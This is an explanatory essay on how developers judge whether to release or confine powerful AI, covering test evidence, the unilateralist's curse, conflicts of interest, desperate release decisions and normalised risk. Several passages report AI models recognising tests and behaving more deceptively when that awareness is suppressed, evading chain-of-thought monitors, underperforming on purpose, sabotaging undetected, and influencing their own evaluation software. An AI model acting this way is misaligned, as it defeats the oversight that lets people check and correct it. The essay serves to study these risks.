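Suppose the guard initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is dangerous, and the AI then passes 100 independent tests. If a safe AI would always pass and a dangerous AI would pass each test with probability 0.99, a dangerous AI would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing them all, and the chance that this AI is dangerous falls to about 3.9%. If a dangerous AI would recognise every test and behave well in it, the chance stays at 10%.

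| Tests passed | How a dangerous AI would behave | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Passes each with probability 0.99 | 3.9% |
| 100 | Recognises half and always passes those; passes the others with probability 0.99 | 6.3% |
| 100 | Recognises and passes all of them | 10% |
| 10 | Passes each with probability 0.5 | 0.01% |

Passing ten tests that a dangerous AI would often fail is much stronger evidence of safety than passing a hundred that it would nearly always pass. More tests also can't make up for doubt about whether the AI recognises them. If the guard thinks a dangerous AI is equally likely to recognise every test or none of them, the chance of danger is still 7.1% after 100 passes, and further passes can't bring it below 5.3%.

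A guard's conclusion also depends on their initial estimate of the chance that the AI is unsafe. After the same 100 passes, if the AI does not recognize the tests, a guard who began at 1% ends below 0.4%, while one who began at 50% is still at 27%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they may go on disagreeing about release. Much of the argument over AI safety arises in the same way, because people bring very different starting estimates to the same test results.

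Real testing is also more complicated than the formula. Safe models fail some tests, and developers respond to a failure by retraining the model and testing it again. Retraining may remove the fault, or it may only teach the model what the testers look for. A developer that repeats this until the model passes would eventually get a perfect score either way, so it can learn little from the score unless it has kept some tests out of the training.

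Anthropic's Risk Report cites experience with older models as one reason to think that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely in its newer ones. That is reasonable if the new models resemble the old, but an older model may have been harmless because it was weak. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the true risk keeps rising as models improve, and that the absence of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets the rise.

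### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections, some from tests and some from real use. The best model they studied rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use about 83% of the time. People did so about 92% of the time.

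Developers also check whether a model says, during a safety test, that it may be in one. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of 29% for the model's awareness of being tested. If a dangerous model recognised 29 of the 100 tests in the example, the remaining chance of danger would be 5.2% instead of 3.9%, so recognition at that rate weakens the evidence without destroying it. But the tests it recognised might be the most important ones. A test of whether an AI would seize control of a company has to offer it an opportunity that rarely arises in ordinary work, which makes the test both informative and easy to spot.

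A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks may underestimate how often this happens. Different methods can give conflicting results. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 voicing suspicions of a test more often than other recent models, while data from Petri, an automated testing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic was confident that the Petri result was wrong. In the Risk Report, it concedes that recognition may be more common than it believes.

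Safe and unsafe models can both recognise a test, so the concern is whether a model behaves differently when it does. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Opus 4.7 by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Deceptive behaviour then rose more sharply than it had in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the finding moderately concerning and released the model. The suppression might have disturbed other things in the model too, but the result suggests that some of the model's good conduct in tests depended on knowing that they were tests.

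A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's reassurance went further than its evidence supported, partly because of test recognition and partly because the AI models that judged Opus 4.8's behaviour were very similar to it and so might share the faults they were meant to find. The post doesn't claim that these problems show Opus 4.8 to be unsafe, but they do leave less support for Anthropic's rating of the alignment risk as "very low".

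### One mistaken developer among five

Even if every developer judges carefully, the most optimistic one decides whether a release happens. If five developers each have a dangerous system and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases its system is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

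In their model, N people can each take some action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but estimates its value with a random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a chance p of mistaking it for beneficial, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person would act about 16% of the time, but at least one of four would act about half the time.

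Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the group's estimates is probably close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to rise as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm. They became the country's most hated pests.

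Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect, and they describe three ways to do this.

- **Talk first.** Developers could share their data and reasoning before deciding. This takes time, they may not know who else has a comparable system, and the information may itself be dangerous. They may also still disagree afterwards.
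- **Discount your own optimism.** A developer could ask what it should believe if everyone else had judged the release harmful, since its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, a person who would act alone on any estimate above 0 should require 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can. The calculation needs a guess at the number of others and a single scale for the benefits and harms, which real decisions rarely offer.
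- **Defer to the group.** Developers could follow existing laws or hold a majority vote and obey it, even if they privately disagree. A national law still leaves the most optimistic country free to act, and the people who can vote may not include those who would suffer.

A vote would greatly reduce the risk in the example. If all five developers could assess each system and their errors remained independent, a majority would wrongly approve a dangerous one only 0.9% of the time. But voting would also block some safe systems. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous. If any of the five could release it alone, at least one almost certainly would. A majority would block it 16% of the time, and if any single developer could veto the release, they would block it 83% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that a veto merely reverses the curse, by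 giving the decision to the most pessimistic person.

Developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of experts, so if one misses a fault, the others may miss it too. If five developers always made the same errors, having them vote on a release wouldn't lower the chance of a wrongful one. Adding outside evaluators who use different methods could help more than adding voters who use the same ones.

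Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the objection that lone dissenters have often done good. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to it would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that the curse partly offset past societies' excessive hostility to independent action. They admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, builds on that admission.

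That correction is less useful for decisions about releasing AI. Ellsberg risked prison, while a developer that releases a profitable model can expect customers and a higher share price. If pressures already favour release, a bias towards it adds to the imbalance. An employee who dissents and warns the public about a dangerous model is more like Ellsberg, and a rule of conformity that silenced such warnings would do harm.

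### When the judge gains from release

The people who decide whether an AI is safe usually work for the company that wants to sell it. They can be sincere and still lean towards the convenient answer. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), where volunteers estimated a company's value on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. The volunteers' estimates favoured their own side, even when the estimates were private and the experimenters rewarded accuracy. This suggests that the volunteers believed what they reported.

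A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much a conflict of interest can distort audits. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

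Some of the Gujarat auditors were probably lying, so the result probably reflects dishonesty as well as wishful thinking. The researchers also changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each change helped. Finally, nobody can check a judgement that an AI's hidden goals are harmless the way they can check a pollution reading, so a biased judge of an AI has more room to err.

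Shared bias would make the unilateralist's curse worse. If the wish to release a system raised each of the five developers' chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one wrongful release would rise from 41% to 67%. The chance of a majority wrongly approving it would rise from 0.9% to 5.8%.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to rely on judges with a stake in the outcome. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached a higher danger level for automating AI research, and that the company released it on the basis of a survey of its own employees. Employees know the work better than outsiders and may have answered honestly. But they also had reasons to hope for a launch, just as Moore's volunteers had reasons to favour their clients.

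The AI may also help judge its own safety. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of the same system card, points out that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to fix faults in the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it. Unlike a human conflict of interest, this problem wouldn't be solved by paying the staff differently.

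Outside reviewers can reduce the bias if they have enough information and can publish what they find. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report on behalf of METR, which tests AI models. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company can veto a review, the public might not hear about an unfavourable one. METR expected different terms in future.

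People with a stake in an AI being judged safe do sometimes become less confident that it is. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had rated the alignment risk of another model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. By 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic explained that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change went against its commercial interest, but was too small to stop it from releasing the new models.

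### Whether safety measures can make a disaster worse

All of this assumes that better safety work makes people safer. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) challenge that assumption in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

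Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

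Together these premises imply that we shouldn't take the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, because a reader who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false. The puzzle doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

Suppose, for example, that an AI's power doubles every year and that the harm from a failure grows with it. Without safety measures, it fails in year 2 and causes 4 units of harm. With them, it first fails in year 6 and causes 64 units, 16 times as much. If the measures also gave the AI some chance of never failing, that chance would have to exceed about 94% for them to reduce the expected harm. The argument can therefore hold even if failure is far from certain.

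A stronger objection to the argument concerns what happens after the first failure. If developers carried on and their unprotected AI failed again in years 4 and 6, the harm would total 4 + 16 + 64, or 84 units, which is worse than 64. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist will destroy a town and a city whatever anyone does. Saving a village from him is obviously still right, even though it makes his first attack larger. They answer that the cases may differ, because an early AI disaster might lead people to prevent later ones. Whether their argument succeeds depends heavily on whether a small disaster would make developers stop.

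The paper also discusses people who expect safety to improve faster than danger, and gives several reasons to doubt this. Every precaution depends on fallible people, and near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, and each lapse would do more harm as AI became more powerful. These are reasons for pessimism, but they don't make failure certain.

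Other people would try to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues count containment as an example of this approach, but they concede that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so they might be worth having.

Confinement can limit the harm an AI does, but it can also give developers the confidence to take larger risks. An AI that turns out to have bad values can do less damage if it is still confined. Developers can also see its failures while they do little harm, which answers part of the argument for letting an AI fail early. But a good record in confinement may persuade developers to build a much stronger AI and release it, and a failure would then do more harm. Better safety technology could make an AI race more dangerous in the same way.

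Some readers of the paper objected that its argument was about the wrong safety measures. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* wrote that the central proposal is to pause or halt development, which in the paper's analogy would mean asking the climber to come down. Another remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to align an AI. If that is right, withholding safety measures won't keep AI from becoming more powerful, and the third premise is much weaker.

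### The case for trusting Astra and Opus 5.5

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each explained why they thought a new, more powerful model was safe enough to release. OpenAI had paused some of the training of its model, GPT-6 Astra, over the summer. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety framework. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to base its case for safety on the model's values and on safeguards, because it couldn't argue that Astra was too weak to do serious harm.

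OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites as evidence a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within what its users had authorised.

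But OpenAI reported in the same document that Astra was harder to monitor. One of OpenAI's main ways to detect misbehaviour is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol could and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

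The halved number of flags therefore doesn't show whether Astra behaved better than Sol or hid its misbehaviour better. If Sol had misbehaved 100 times and the monitors had caught 80% of the cases, there would have been 80 flags. Astra could get 40 flags by misbehaving 50 times with the same rate of detection, or by misbehaving 100 times with only 40% caught.

OpenAI had reasons to prefer the first explanation. The evasion occurred largely in tests where people had asked for it, and OpenAI's monitors examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning, so many harmful acts should remain visible. Its other alignment tests also favoured Astra. OpenAI nevertheless called for ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Its chief scientist was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new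 Astra model*. He and several colleagues had helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, questioned whether some of the apparently better behaviour was good news or a warning sign.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it could still argue that the model was safe in some areas because its abilities were limited. Anthropic judged in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5.5 could help people make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It also judged that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers, and found no lasting doubling in the company's pace of development that it could attribute to AI. External testing supported the conclusion about research. Anthropic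 kept the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic relied largely on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios to assess the values of Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far and was much less likely than other recent models to overstep its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which may be harder for a model to dismiss as artificial. It acknowledged that the testing "still has limits".

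Opus 5.5 looked less safe in some tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when acting as an agent on security tasks. The confidence that justified its release was therefore partly confidence in those safeguards, which stayed in place. Anyone who proposed to remove them, for example by publishing the weights, would need separate evidence that the model was safe without them.

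## Release in desperate circumstances

A guard may release an AI even if they believe it will probably kill them. The economist James Miller pointed out in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that someone close to death, perhaps because they were ill or losing a war, might free a dangerous AI that had a small chance of saving them. Sotala included this argument in his list of reasons an AI might be released, and noted that the choice would be rational for someone who mainly valued their own survival.

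### A guard who is about to die

Suppose an ill guard has a 5% chance of surviving if the AI stays confined. If the guard releases it, the AI has a 10% chance of saving everyone and a 90% chance of killing everyone. Nobody else is otherwise in danger. Release would therefore raise the guard's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and lower everyone else's by 90.

A guard who cares only about their own survival releases the AI. Suppose any other guard values their own survival at 1 and the survival of everyone else combined at w. Release is worthwhile to them only if 0.05 > 0.90w, so w must be less than 1/18. Very few people are that selfish, and a parent who would die to save one of their children has a w above 1.

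But an ill guard also has a strong motive to think well of the AI. If they wrongly believed that it had a 95% chance of saving everyone, they would expect release to raise their own chance of survival by 90 points and lower other people's by only 5. They would release it with any w below 18, so even a guard who cared a great deal about others could make a terrible mistake.

The calculation also changes if other people are in mortal danger. Let s be their chance of survival while the AI stays confined. Release then lowers that chance by s − 0.10 instead of 0.90.

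| Others' chance of survival without release (s) | The guard releases if w is |
|---|---|
| 100% | below 1/18 |
| 50% | below 1/8 |
| 15% | below 1 |
| 10% or less | anything |

If a pandemic were going to kill 95% of all people, s would be 5%, and releasing the AI would double everyone's chance of survival. A completely unselfish guard would release it, and might be right to do so.

Losing a war rarely endangers everyone in the world. Suppose a country of 50 million people faces an enemy that will kill 95% of them. On average, releasing the AI would save 2.5 million more of them but kill about 7.2 billion of the 7.95 billion people elsewhere. To justify release, the guard would have to value a compatriot about 2,900 times as much as a foreigner. A guard who thought only of their own country would still release the AI in this case, but few defeats are anywhere near that deadly.

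Even in a shared emergency, releasing the AI makes sense only if it is better than using the AI in confinement. But checking a confined AI's work, such as a drug it designed, can take years, and a dying guard or a country weeks from defeat doesn't have that long. Desperate people may therefore have to choose between trusting the AI's work unchecked and going without its help.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, observed that spreading better safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger, because selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. For instance, a selfish guard with a 20% chance of surviving without the AI would not free it if it had a 10% chance of saving them. If a new technique raised that chance to 30%, the guard would free it, and everyone else would face a 70% risk of death from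 an AI that would otherwise have stayed confined.

Miller later became seriously ill himself. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he recounts having a stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain. He believes an AI much smarter than people would probably wipe them out unless somebody first learned to align it, but also that AI may offer his only path to health. He has leaned towards refusing radiation treatment because he thinks AI will either kill everyone, which would make a risky treatment pointless, or soon provide a safer one. He still opposes rapid AI progress. His case is only a weak test of his argument, because he has no AI to release and he puts his risk of another stroke at a few percent a year, which leaves him time to wait.

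### Leaders with little left to lose

People who run organisations can be desperate without being close to death. In 1994 the political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke described how a leader might prolong a losing war, which they called "gambling for resurrection". Citizens can't observe most of what a leader knows about a war, so they judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives them a reason to continue, since they will lose office if they make peace and might keep it if their luck changes.

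Suppose that if a country made peace now, it would lose 10 units and its leader would lose office. If it fights on, it has a 10% chance of losing nothing and a 90% chance of losing 100 units. The country should make peace, because its average loss from fighting on would be 90 units. But the leader does better by fighting on, because that gives a 10% chance of staying in office, and the leader's penalty for a huge defeat is no worse than for a small one.

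Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare fits this pattern fairly well. By the end of 1916 a British blockade was causing hunger in Germany, and its leaders doubted they could win a long war on land. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that submarines could make Britain seek peace within five months if they sank merchant ships without warning. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared this would bring the United States into the war, but he gave way at a meeting on 9 January 1917. The United States declared war in April, Britain held out, and Germany lost.

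The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's rulers expected to lose power at home even after a moderate defeat, so they had little more to lose from a disastrous one. Hundreds of thousands more German soldiers died, but the Kaiser lived in exile until 1941, and Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who had backed the submarine campaign, became president in 1925. But many of the decision-makers also believed Holtzendorff's figures, so overconfidence probably explains part of the decision.

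A failing company can have a similar incentive. In the earlier example, a startup should accept a gamble that could win $1 billion or cause $2 billion of damage, but a company worth $10 billion should refuse it. If the large company lost its customers to a rival and its value fell below $1 billion, its shareholders would gain from accepting too. An established developer close to bankruptcy could therefore be as willing as a startup to release a dangerous AI.

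The argument is weaker if the AI might kill the leader too. Suppose a prime minister is about to lose an election, and life out of office is worth 80% as much to them as life in office. If the AI will either keep them in power or kill everyone, releasing it is in their interest only if they think the chance of staying in power is above 80%. A dictator who expects his successors to execute him might release it for even a tiny chance of staying in power. Ordinary failure in politics or business therefore gives leaders a motive to risk great damage, but seldom a motive to risk extinction, unless they doubt that the danger is real.

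A leader also needs other people to carry out the order. In late October 1918, while Germany was seeking an armistice, its naval commanders planned a last attack on the stronger British fleet. Sailors on several ships refused to take part, and the commanders called off the attack. The guards of a confined AI could also refuse to release it. But releasing an AI might take only one engineer with the right access, rather than the thousands of willing sailors a fleet needs.

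No developer, government or employee is known to have released a confined AI out of desperation. That is weak evidence about what people would do, because until recently no AI could plausibly have saved anyone from imminent death or defeat. Miller's argument and the research on wars show that the motive makes sense, but neither shows how often it would lead to a release.

### The price of wealth and longer lives

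Some writers treat death from ordinary ageing and disease as an emergency that could justify using a dangerous AI. Whether it does depends on what people would gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used economic models to work out how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. He assumed in his first model that an AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and that each year of use carries a risk δ of killing everyone.

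Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a person's yearly consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so their v is about 6. Another year of using the AI is worthwhile as long as v is less than g/δ. As people become richer, extra money matters less and v rises, so they should eventually stop using the AI.

How soon they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (economists call this log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a maximum as consumption grows. To illustrate, Jones made up values of 10% for g and 1% for δ, which imply that people should use the AI until v reaches 10.

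| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ were 2% instead, g/δ would be 5. That is below the current value of v, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, even with log utility. People with little to spend have a lower v, so they could reasonably accept risks that the rich would refuse.

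In his second model the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. Jones compared growth of 10% a year with a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite immediately, and considered what would happen if the AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks of extinction that would still be worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
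|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results for log utility unappealing because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, while a doubled lifespan justifies a risk above 25%. Extra consumption soon adds little to a person's wellbeing, but extra years of life are directly comparable with the years that extinction would take away. So the case for gambling on AI depends mainly on whether its medical advances would extend lives that much.

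Jones's total includes everyone who will ever be born, with less weight on later lives. If AI doesn't lengthen life, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite consumption with a γ of 2, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount on the future disappears. But if AI lengthens life, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because an enormous number of future people would live longer too.

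That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that lives never get longer without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century later, most future people would get the benefit without the gamble. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though he notes that many people would consider extinction worse.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases where his original results had shown no pause.

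### Ageing as an emergency

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human values could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If the AI only lengthened the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

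But a higher average can hide an outcome that few people would call an improvement. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of people who die. An AI that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would leave people with 42 years on average, which is more than 40. Bostrom's later models allow for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many, but the adjustment he takes from health economics would lower the 97% limit only to about 93%.

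The simple choice also ignores the possibility that waiting makes the AI safer. Bostrom next assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage every year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. To maximise life expectancy, people should launch as soon as the risk is no more than

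(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This gives the following waits for two starting levels of risk:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. Valuing later years less makes people more cautious. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people who discount later years by 3% a year should launch when it reaches 15% instead of 19%.

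The best time to launch also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk falls by 10% a year, somebody with 60 years left should wait until it is down to 13%, somebody with 10 years left should launch at 48%, and somebody with one year left at 90%. Miller's dying guard is therefore an extreme case of an existing conflict between the old and the young. Bostrom argues that prioritizing the worst off would bring the launch forward, since the poor and the sick have less to lose and the sick can't wait. He acknowledges that an old person might prefer a delay for a grandchild's sake, but thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents may roughly balance this.

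Even so, in many scenarios in Bostrom's more detailed model, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly, then confine it for months or a few years before launching it for general use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest just after a deployable AI exists, because researchers can then study the real system under controlled conditions. After perhaps a year, they will have made the easiest improvements, and further delay will achieve less.

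In another version, researchers test the AI repeatedly while they improve it. They launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, which works better than any launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. Someone who is old or ill, or whose company is failing, may be unwilling to do that.

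Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, and leaves future generations to later work. This assumption matters more than any other in the paper. In 2003 he had argued that even a very long delay that made extinction less likely could be worthwhile if future people count equally. He says his new calculations don't by themselves support any policy, and he lists ways a pause could do harm, such as driving research into secret military projects or turning into a permanent ban.

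### People who have not agreed

Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have risky surgery. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) had already objected that AI companies don't give the people they endanger a similar choice. He imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even greater duty to hold back, because the company head doesn't know the odds, endangers eight billion people and hasn't asked them. He grants that AI could also do far more good than saving five minutes.

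Häggström doesn't demand that the risk be zero, and he declines to name an exact limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his own limit at 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect people from other dangers. Häggström points out that such a limit can't apply separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. He also avoids relying on the interests of future generations, since he considers the danger to people now alive reason enough to stop.

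Consent is difficult to apply to a decision that affects everyone. If each person could veto an AI, nobody could ever release one, and the same rule would have prevented most large engineering projects. If a majority decides, some people must bear a risk they rejected. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. *Full speed ahead!*, his direct reply to Bostrom, suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent.

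Bostrom's defenders could answer that the dying haven't agreed to wait. A majority that votes for ten years of delay may deprive hundreds of millions of people of a cure. That is a serious harm, but it doesn't give the dying a right to endanger everyone else. In the United States, a 2018 law lets terminally ill patients try some drugs that regulators haven't approved. Those patients risk their own lives, which are already nearly over, but a patient who released a dangerous AI would also risk the lives of healthy people who might have had 60 years left.

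Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's calculation assumes they want. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey on that exact question, and a terminally ill person might answer differently. But many people care about their descendants or about humanity continuing, and a calculation of their own remaining years leaves this out.

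Häggström's argument is weaker in a sudden emergency. Doctors treat an unconscious patient without asking, because they can presume the patient would want to live. If a pandemic were going to kill 95% of humanity within weeks, a guard might reasonably presume the same about everyone. Ageing doesn't justify that presumption, because it leaves plenty of time to ask people what they want.

Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage the leaders of AI companies to hurry, and he named Dario Amodei of Anthropic in particular. Later in 2026 Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, so the paper doesn't seem to have had that effect on him.

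## Gradual loosening, and advice that nobody overrules

Confinement can end without anyone choosing to end it. A developer might connect a model to one more database, drop an approval step that annoys the staff, and later let the model run overnight. Each change gives the model a little more freedom, but nobody decides on the total. Confinement can also end with the limits still in place, if the people who should be judging the AI's advice get used to following it.

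### The space shuttle's O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it. NASA had known since 1981 that gas sometimes eroded the rings. In a 1996 book on NASA's launch decisions, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a pattern she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

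In Vaughan's account, NASA went through the same steps again and again:

1. Engineers found damage that the design didn't allow for.
2. NASA officially recognised it as a possible danger.
3. Engineers studied the evidence and sometimes made a repair.
4. NASA officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

When damage appeared again, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design, which allowed none. If each review accepted a risk 10% higher than the one before, no single review would look reckless, but after 20 reviews the risk would be 6.7 times its original level.

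The repairs seemed to work. Engineers used a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In April 1985 a ring in one booster's nozzle failed to seal at all, and the gas began to erode the backup ring. NASA then made the problem a formal bar to launching, but waived it before every later flight. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that the agency's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

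The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They didn't have enough data to prove it was unsafe, and the managers went ahead. The burden of proof should have been on the people who wanted to fly, but by then it had shifted to anyone who wanted a delay.

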